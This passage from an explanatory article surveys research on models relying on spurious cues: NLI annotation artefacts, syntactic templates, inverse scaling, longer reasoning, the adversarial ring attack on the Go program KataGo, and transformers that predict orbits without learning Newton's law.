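| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its clues. Memorising MNLI should not have given them this advantage, because the items were new. When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the items without the clues. So models seem to be able to label MNLI items without nouns more because of clues in the wording than because they remember the test.

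Direct checks for contamination supported the same conclusion. The researchers hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. On sentence-pair tasks the model recovered 43% to 70% of the words, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence, a shortcut that looked like memorisation. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and it was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI. They also searched OLMo's public pretraining data and found that items whose premises appeared there lost about as much accuracy as the others. This search could find only exact copies, and it covered the data of an earlier OLMo version.

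The larger OLMo 3 model scored higher than the smaller one on intact ANLI items (61.6% versus 51.4%), but the two kept almost the same share of their MNLI accuracy when the nouns were removed. Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, and the only one that kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. This is only a hint that reasoning reduces the effect of the clues, because it comes from one model and 400 items per task.

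Deleting nouns shows what a model *can* do with the remaining clues, which may differ from what it does with complete sentences. On the intact new items without clues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they can evidently draw inferences when the wording doesn't give the answer away. The gap between easy and hard MNLI items has also narrowed, from 23.5 points for the best system that Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018 to 6.2 points for OLMo 3 32B (93.6% on easy items and 87.4% on hard ones). The two studies used different classifiers to split the items, but they were about equally accurate. On this task, reliance on the wording of the hypothesis seems to have decreased, not just become harder to detect, even though the clues are still in the dataset.

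### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Sentence structure can be a proxy too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The nonsense question has the same sequence of parts of speech as the real one, and the model may have learned to associate that sequence with questions about geography.

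To test this, the team fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area, such as places or creative works, had its own sentence structure. The wording was deliberately neutral, so a statement might describe a city and its country only as having "a fundamental association". The team then changed the words, rephrased the sentences, or put a fact into the structure that belonged to another subject. The table gives accuracy for the versions of OLMo 2 that follow instructions.

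| Parameters | Structure from training | Same structure, opposite words | Rephrased | Another subject's structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Larger models handled rephrasing better, but the largest did slightly worse than the smallest when a fact appeared in another subject's structure. Replacing key words with their opposites had almost no effect as long as the structure stayed the same. In the fine-tuning data, structure always matched subject, just as shape always matched position in the pictures of stars and moons. The models' earlier training on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text did not prevent the shortcut. Nonsense sentences like the one about Paris were less effective in this experiment, with accuracy of only 13% to 24% when random words filled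 the familiar structure.

Models in ordinary use may also have this problem, but this is less certain. Shaib and colleagues took templates from a public instruction-tuning collection and asked models to judge the sentiment of tweets. For each model, they called a template familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar if it did not. After they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with the familiar templates and 36% with the unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

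This way of sorting templates favours the hypothesis, because a template that is merely confusing will probably produce wrong answers both before and after the synonyms go in, whatever the model has learned about sentence structure. The researchers also describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because they don't know whether those models trained on the collection. They tested no reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that models can learn this shortcut, not how often they do.

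### Where larger models do worse

On a few tasks, larger models have relied on a misleading pattern more than smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such task called hindsight neglect, from a 2023 collection of inverse-scaling tasks. A model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt includes worked examples with correct answers, but judging each bet by whether it paid off would give the same answers. The test question describes a bet with good odds that lost, or one with bad odds that won. Small models scored at about chance, and models trained with more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations scored below it. The larger models were able to learn a pattern from the examples, but they learned to judge bets by their outcomes instead of their odds.

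Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for problems in ordinary benchmarks on which small models outperform large ones. The study compared 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Large models did better on 48.1% of the problems and small models on 7.7%. On the problems where small models did better, they averaged 66.1%, compared with 41.5% for large models.

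Hakim attributes these reversals to long-winded answers that lead large models into errors. In a follow-up with seven models, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26.3 points and cut their deficit against the smaller models from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the mathematics and science problems, the large models overtook the smaller ones. However, Hakim chose these problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have produced some improvement. Giving long-winded answers is also a different fault from relying on a proxy. The study supports the claim that prompting can make a larger model look worse more strongly than it supports the claim that size encourages shortcuts.

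The effect of model size can also depend on the training method. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with misleading correlations. On one instruction-following task, the largest model scored highest after training on comparisons between better and worse answers (38.2%, against 37.2% and 35.8% for the others), but lowest after training on example answers alone (31.4%, against 33.4% and 33.8%). These differences are too small to support a general rule in either direction.

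### Longer reasoning and less relevant clues

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers can let them reason for longer, which uses more computation per question without changing the model or its training data. This usually improves their answers, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which it can make them worse.

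In one of these tasks, models predicted the grades of 500 real students from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Sleep and stress sound relevant, so a model that keeps looking for factors can easily find a reason to include them.

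Worked examples largely corrected this. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, Claude Opus 4's predictions kept tracking study hours however long it reasoned. The models' written reasoning suggests that they looked for the most similar students among the examples. With examples in the prompt, longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy in eight of the nine models, but it still made o3-mini less accurate.

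Even without examples, only Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 got worse when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B improved, and Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and QwQ 32B showed no clear trend. When the models chose for themselves how long to reason, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse in their longer answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to models from late 2026.

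Another of the tasks tested how models respond to familiar wording. A prompt mentions a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often recognised the paradox and began to apply its usual solution, and their accuracy fell as they reasoned for longer. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise.

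Longer reasoning did not worsen every known shortcut. Gema and colleagues also ran tasks from the 2023 inverse-scaling collection, on which larger models had done worse, and found that longer reasoning did little harm. Tasks on which larger models do worse may therefore fail to expose problems with longer reasoning.

### Editing the clue out of the question

Worked examples reduce a model's reliance on a misleading clue without retraining it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to do this. Suppose a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies and uses gender as a proxy. A second language model rewrites each biography to produce one version for each gender, keeping everything else the same. The first model answers both versions, and the user averages the answers.

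The method relies on the same addition of log-odds as the cow and camel example. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's log-odds for an occupation are the sum of a part that depends on the job-related content and a part that depends only on gender. If 80% of the surgeons' biographies in the training data used "he", compared with 50% of the other biographies, "he" would add ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 to the log-odds of "surgeon" and "she" would add ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Averaging over the "he" and "she" versions of a biography gives the same prediction whichever pronoun the original contained.

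The best version of the method often performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the proxy did not help predict the label, in tests on two text classification benchmarks and six language models. The method requires a known proxy that an editor can change without altering the rest of the text.

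## A Go program that misjudged encircling groups

The systems described so far learned from examples that people had collected. A program that plays a board game can generate as many of its own examples as computing time allows, and each game is labelled correctly because the rules determine who won. If a huge supply of correctly labelled data were enough to remove proxies, Go programs should have none.

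### Stones, liberties and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in *atari*, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

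A group is *alive* if the opponent can never capture it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but can't fill either one first because a stone placed there would have no liberties. A group is *dead* if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. When neighbouring black and white groups both lack two eyes, the players race to capture each other's group, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

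### How KataGo makes its own data

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu introduced in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Given a board position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, then chooses a move. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

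KataGo trains by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search preferred, and its estimates of who will win match the results. The improved network then plays the next games. This is essentially the method of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. Training the KataGo network used in the main experiments below took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The network had about 2.9 billion training positions, according to its file name on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

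That network played about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and was much stronger than the best people when it used 4,096 visits per move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a head start. He received two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin won by avoiding fights and playing for territory.

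### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's parameters. It started with random play against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

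The team's first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring in time, and the attacker captured all of it.

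| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker took about 14% as much computing to train as KataGo, and it was not a good Go player. Amateurs beat it, including Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go. One flaw in that test, according to the team's page *Human games*, is that the attacker chose its moves as if its human opponent were KataGo.

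Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it had never trained against either.

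### What KataGo had learned about life and death

KataGo's training target was correct, since a network that predicted the winner perfectly would be what its designers wanted. Its misjudgement of the ring is therefore a wrong-feature error. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before losing the ring. Its judgement of which groups live must be accurate in ordinary positions, or it could not beat professionals. Whatever features it used to judge this were reliable in those positions but not in large rings.

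CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* notes that such rings seldom occur in human games, and large rings whose survival is in doubt probably appear in fewer than one game in 1,000.

Wu has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points, and a count of liberties would have to build up along a chain of stones. Such a count stops at the end of a straight chain, but on a ring it could go round again and include the same liberties twice. A ring with six liberties would then look as safe as a group with twelve. This is only an illustration of how a local rule might fail.

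To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The values were similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests where the misjudgement arises, but not what rule the network follows.

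A language model that plays Go shows a similar weakness on a simpler question. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether such a model could tell if a move puts a group in atari, using pairs of positions in which the same move does so in only one. The model got both right in only 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" both times in 58.1%. It was also less accurate for larger groups. It seems to have recognised how a group short of liberties looks locally without reliably counting the liberties.

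### Why more self-play did not expose the error

In self-play, the same network evaluates the position for both sides. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture by spending several moves filling its liberties. Because the network rates the ring as safe, those moves look wasted, so White plays elsewhere. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the estimate. The program's own error thus helps keep exceptions out of its data, whereas a photograph collection may include cows on beaches by chance. Playing more games then adds more data but little variety.

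Longer training did not remove the weakness either. The attacker trained against KataGo's final network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, when neither version used search. It did poorly against a much earlier version, which apparently had different weaknesses.

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and self-play should already have found any easily discovered exploit. But a real program explores only a tiny part of the game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested self-play on a much simpler game whose perfect strategy is known. In the recorded games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, whenever a perfect move could win, the program found it. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, it matched the perfect strategy only 60.9% and 47.4% of the time, respectively, and became consistent only near the end of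 the game.

### Training on rings

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

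Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. One alternated training between KataGo and an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The table shows how new attackers did against each defended program.

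| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

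All of these attackers won by capturing rings. The repairs made attacks harder. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, whereas the undefended network had lost 72% even at 10 million. But Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so every defended KataGo network in the table lost to some new attacker while playing at a superhuman level.

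The networks had learned to handle particular rings. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker beat it with a smaller group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that people find such differences subtle and that they hardly change how difficult the ring is to defend. BERT generalised unevenly in a similar way when it was trained on some HANS sentence templates and tested on others. Rings can differ in size, in the number of liberties and in whether the group inside is alive, so there are very many possible combinations. Even 18% of training games may cover few of them if the opponent always builds much the same ring.

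Training on rings also did not fix unrelated weaknesses. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give up two stones in positions where KataGo then needed to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. That rule almost never affects the best move, and the network's predictions in these positions hardly depended on the rule. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more, probably because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

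### A different network

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer entirely by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

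Combining convolutional and transformer layers seems to help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attacker's estimated chance of success was 23.91% against the mixed network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. However, these games came from an existing attacker, and defended versions of KataGo also did well against attackers they had already faced.

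Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. This suggests that the rarity of rings in the training data matters at least as much as who plays the games. Self-play makes the problem worse mainly because it gives the program no incentive to seek out rings.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or training a varied population of players instead of a single one. The amount of computing needed is an obstacle, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. Wang and colleagues think that with far more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical. Testing could also rely less on attackers if a network's judgement were checked against proven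 answers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that prove whether a group lives, which would provide those answers. The newest KataGo network in the attack experiments dates from May 2024, and training has continued since, so current versions may be harder to beat.

### Does every player have blind spots?

As Wang and colleagues accept, perfect play in Go is out of reach, so any player must have weaknesses that a sufficiently dedicated opponent could find. Their attacker could also play endlessly against an opponent that never changed, an advantage no human challenger has. A professional whose play never changed might also lose to some specialised strategy. Wu, quoted by Scientific American, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

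The objection explains why KataGo has a weakness, but not why the weakness is so elementary. People can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games to the same plan, whereas a professional who lost a large ring this way would probably watch for it in the next game. Pelrine's games also show that someone who knows the plan doesn't need endless practice against a frozen copy of KataGo to win. Pelrine could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win, even though the world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win a match against KataGo.

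The ring was much harder to discover than to exploit. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

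## A model that predicted orbits without learning gravity

KataGo eventually lost games because of its weakness. A model can also answer almost perfectly on its own task without having learned the intended concept, and then only a different task reveals the gap. Planetary motion is a good test of this because two different accounts predict the same paths. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, *F* = *G m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

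Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained only on orbits had learned Newton's account of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became two tokens, and trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

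The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions that were not in its training data. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming the planet stays put. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

The team uses a test they call an *inductive bias probe* to examine how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. In their simplest case, a token moves along a line of five positions, starting at the left end. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. If a model has learned that position is what matters, it should treat the two sequences alike in any new task that depends on position.

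To check this, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different labellings and compare the copies' answers on other sequences. Sequences that end in the same position should get the same answer, and sequences that end in different positions should often get different ones. Each of these two properties gets a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The probe measures consistency instead of accuracy because there may be several equally legitimate ways to extend the labels.

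For orbits, the underlying state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels were weighted sums of these quantities. The team compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Asking for the force

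Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. They first fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 others.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the full force can't be calculated from the path alone. The researchers therefore included two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay constant within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance.

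They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best describes a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. They did this for five random samples of test points, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula recovered from the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | *F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
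| Galaxy 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

The experiment is convincing evidence that the predicted forces don't follow an inverse-square law. It is much weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and the search for formulas could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. If the predictions have no simple pattern, the search will probably return whatever formula happens to fit each sample.

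The result also held in an easier version of the task. The team trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses, so that both bodies moved noticeably. The recovered formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which does weaken with distance, but exponentially rather than with the inverse square of distance.

### Why ellipses were enough

Nothing in the training data favored Newton's law of gravity over a rule about ellipses. Vafa and colleagues left out the small pulls between planets and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which describes motion along an ellipse. Every path was therefore an exact ellipse, and both rules fit all 20 billion tokens. Despite its size, the dataset lacked the variety needed to tell the rules apart, as did the data in which stars and moons always appeared in the same corners. Asking the network for the force served as the conflict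 test.

Even cruder rules can work when the steps are short and the bins are coarse. Suppose a model continues a planet's last movement in a straight line. If the planet is one astronomical unit (the Earth's distance from the Sun) from a Sun-like star, gravity bends its path away from that line by about 0.0145 units in a weekly step. The bins are 0.0143 units wide, so the straight line misses by about one bin. At Jupiter's distance the bend is 27 times smaller, far less than a bin. A model can therefore do well on many single steps while almost ignoring gravity. But straight lines can't explain the network's accurate predictions 100 steps ahead, so it must have captured something about the shape of the orbits.

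### Othello and its legal moves

The board game Othello allows a similar test. Two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, giving them only the list of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, which suggests that it tracked the state of the board. The table compares this transformer with the same network fine-tuned from random starting values.

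| Test | No pretraining | Pretrained on games |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Probe: different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more tiles? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more tiles along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

On the probe, pretraining left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. The second score fell for all five types of network.

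One reason is that predicting a legal move doesn't require knowing the whole board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and confusing them doesn't lower a model's score when it is judged on legality. The pretrained transformer confused such boards more, scoring 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its incorrect reconstructions often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

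The questions in the last three rows of the table also depend on the board, but pretraining helped with all of them, by 20 percentage points in one case. The network must therefore have learned a good deal about where the tiles are. The probe results may differ because the network also tracks other things, such as the order of the moves. The probe used openings made from the same moves in different orders, so a network that generalised partly by order would give different answers for identical boards even if it represented the board correctly.

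### General language models on physics tasks

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun, with the strength of the gravitational force given for ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. These values were labeled only as "outcomes" in the prompt. The models did poorly on most of the five solar systems tested.

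All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they had the concept but failed to recognise that it applied. The test is too small to show much about how often this happens.

Newer models do better when they know they are looking for a law and can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that change over time or hidden particles. To pass, a model had to predict the motion of new particles and explain the physics correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 36%, although GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of all the models. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers.

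Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, found a similar gap on 118 problems from current science. When two models' formulas fitted the data unequally well, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a peak that doesn't exist.

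In a separate part of the study, the models ran simulated experiments to recover a published law that the researchers had changed by adding new terms. A model that recovered only the published form scored 50%. GPT-6 averaged 72% and GPT-5.5 averaged 58%, so the newer model was clearly better at finding structure it could not have memorised, but it was not clearly better on scientific validity.

### Changing the coordinates and the context

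In *From Kepler to Newton*, the most direct reply to the orbit experiment, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the binned coordinates were part of the problem. Each bin begins training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. They tried to recover the coordinates from these lists in the network Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear formula. The formula explained about 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

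More data improved the map. In a simplified task with a point swinging back and forth, doubling the data cut the unexplained variation by a factor of about 2.2, and halving the number of bins cut it by about 2.5. But with 7,000 bins, the gains slowed as the data grew, and giving each bin a longer list of numbers helped little.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and trained transformers on the coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better than the binned ones but still did not learn Newton's account of gravity. What they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could predict from the networks' internal values.

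| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network given many past positions apparently fits an ellipse to the path and continues it, while one given only a few computes something close to the force. The network given more positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lower prediction error would therefore pick the one that had learned Kepler's account of orbits.

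The conference-page summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says the key is to build in a few simple assumptions rather than provide more data or larger models. These assumptions are weaker than those in earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, in which a network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. But restricting the model to two positions is still a strong hint, because Newton's equation needs exactly a position and a velocity, and two positions supply both.

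The hint works only because Liu and colleagues gave every system the same central mass. If the star's mass varies, as it did in the original experiment, two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, so the network would need at least a third. A network limited to two positions also has little alternative to computing the force, because over a short step the next position is nearly a straight-line continuation plus a multiple of the force.

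### Do larger models converge on reality?

Both orbit studies used small, specialised networks, and there is a well-known argument that large general ones should behave differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more data and tasks. They argue that few internal representations suit many tasks at once, and that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one. They also expect networks' preference for simple solutions to contribute to this convergence.

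Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the more capable ones represented pictures more similarly to one another. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the pictures that an image model placed nearest to it, then checked how many of the matching captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

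The orbit model doesn't refute this hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues limit it to systems that do many tasks and accept that a specialised system may do well with shortcuts. Their appeal to simplicity is less convincing, because in Waterbirds the background was the easier feature to extract. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them, and an accurate statistical model of the web would include the link between watermarks and cartons.

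Researchers have since disputed how much networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two networks have nothing in common. One reason is that longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance when there are few examples. Another is that researchers tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After this correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, but networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting for the choice of layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges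 remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more similar than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on a common scale), so some of the similarity comes from shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that model size inflates scores on this scale, which makes the exact figures hard to interpret.

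Even strong convergence between models would not show whether they had learned the intended concepts or proxies. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations. For example, cows often appear in fields in both photographs and captions, so an image model and a language model could have very similar representations of cows while both relied on the grass.

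### Absent or only unused

A model that fails the probe does not use the concept to generalise from a few examples. It may still contain the concept and underuse it, as the Waterbirds networks did. The Othello transformer seems to do this, since it does well on questions about tiles.

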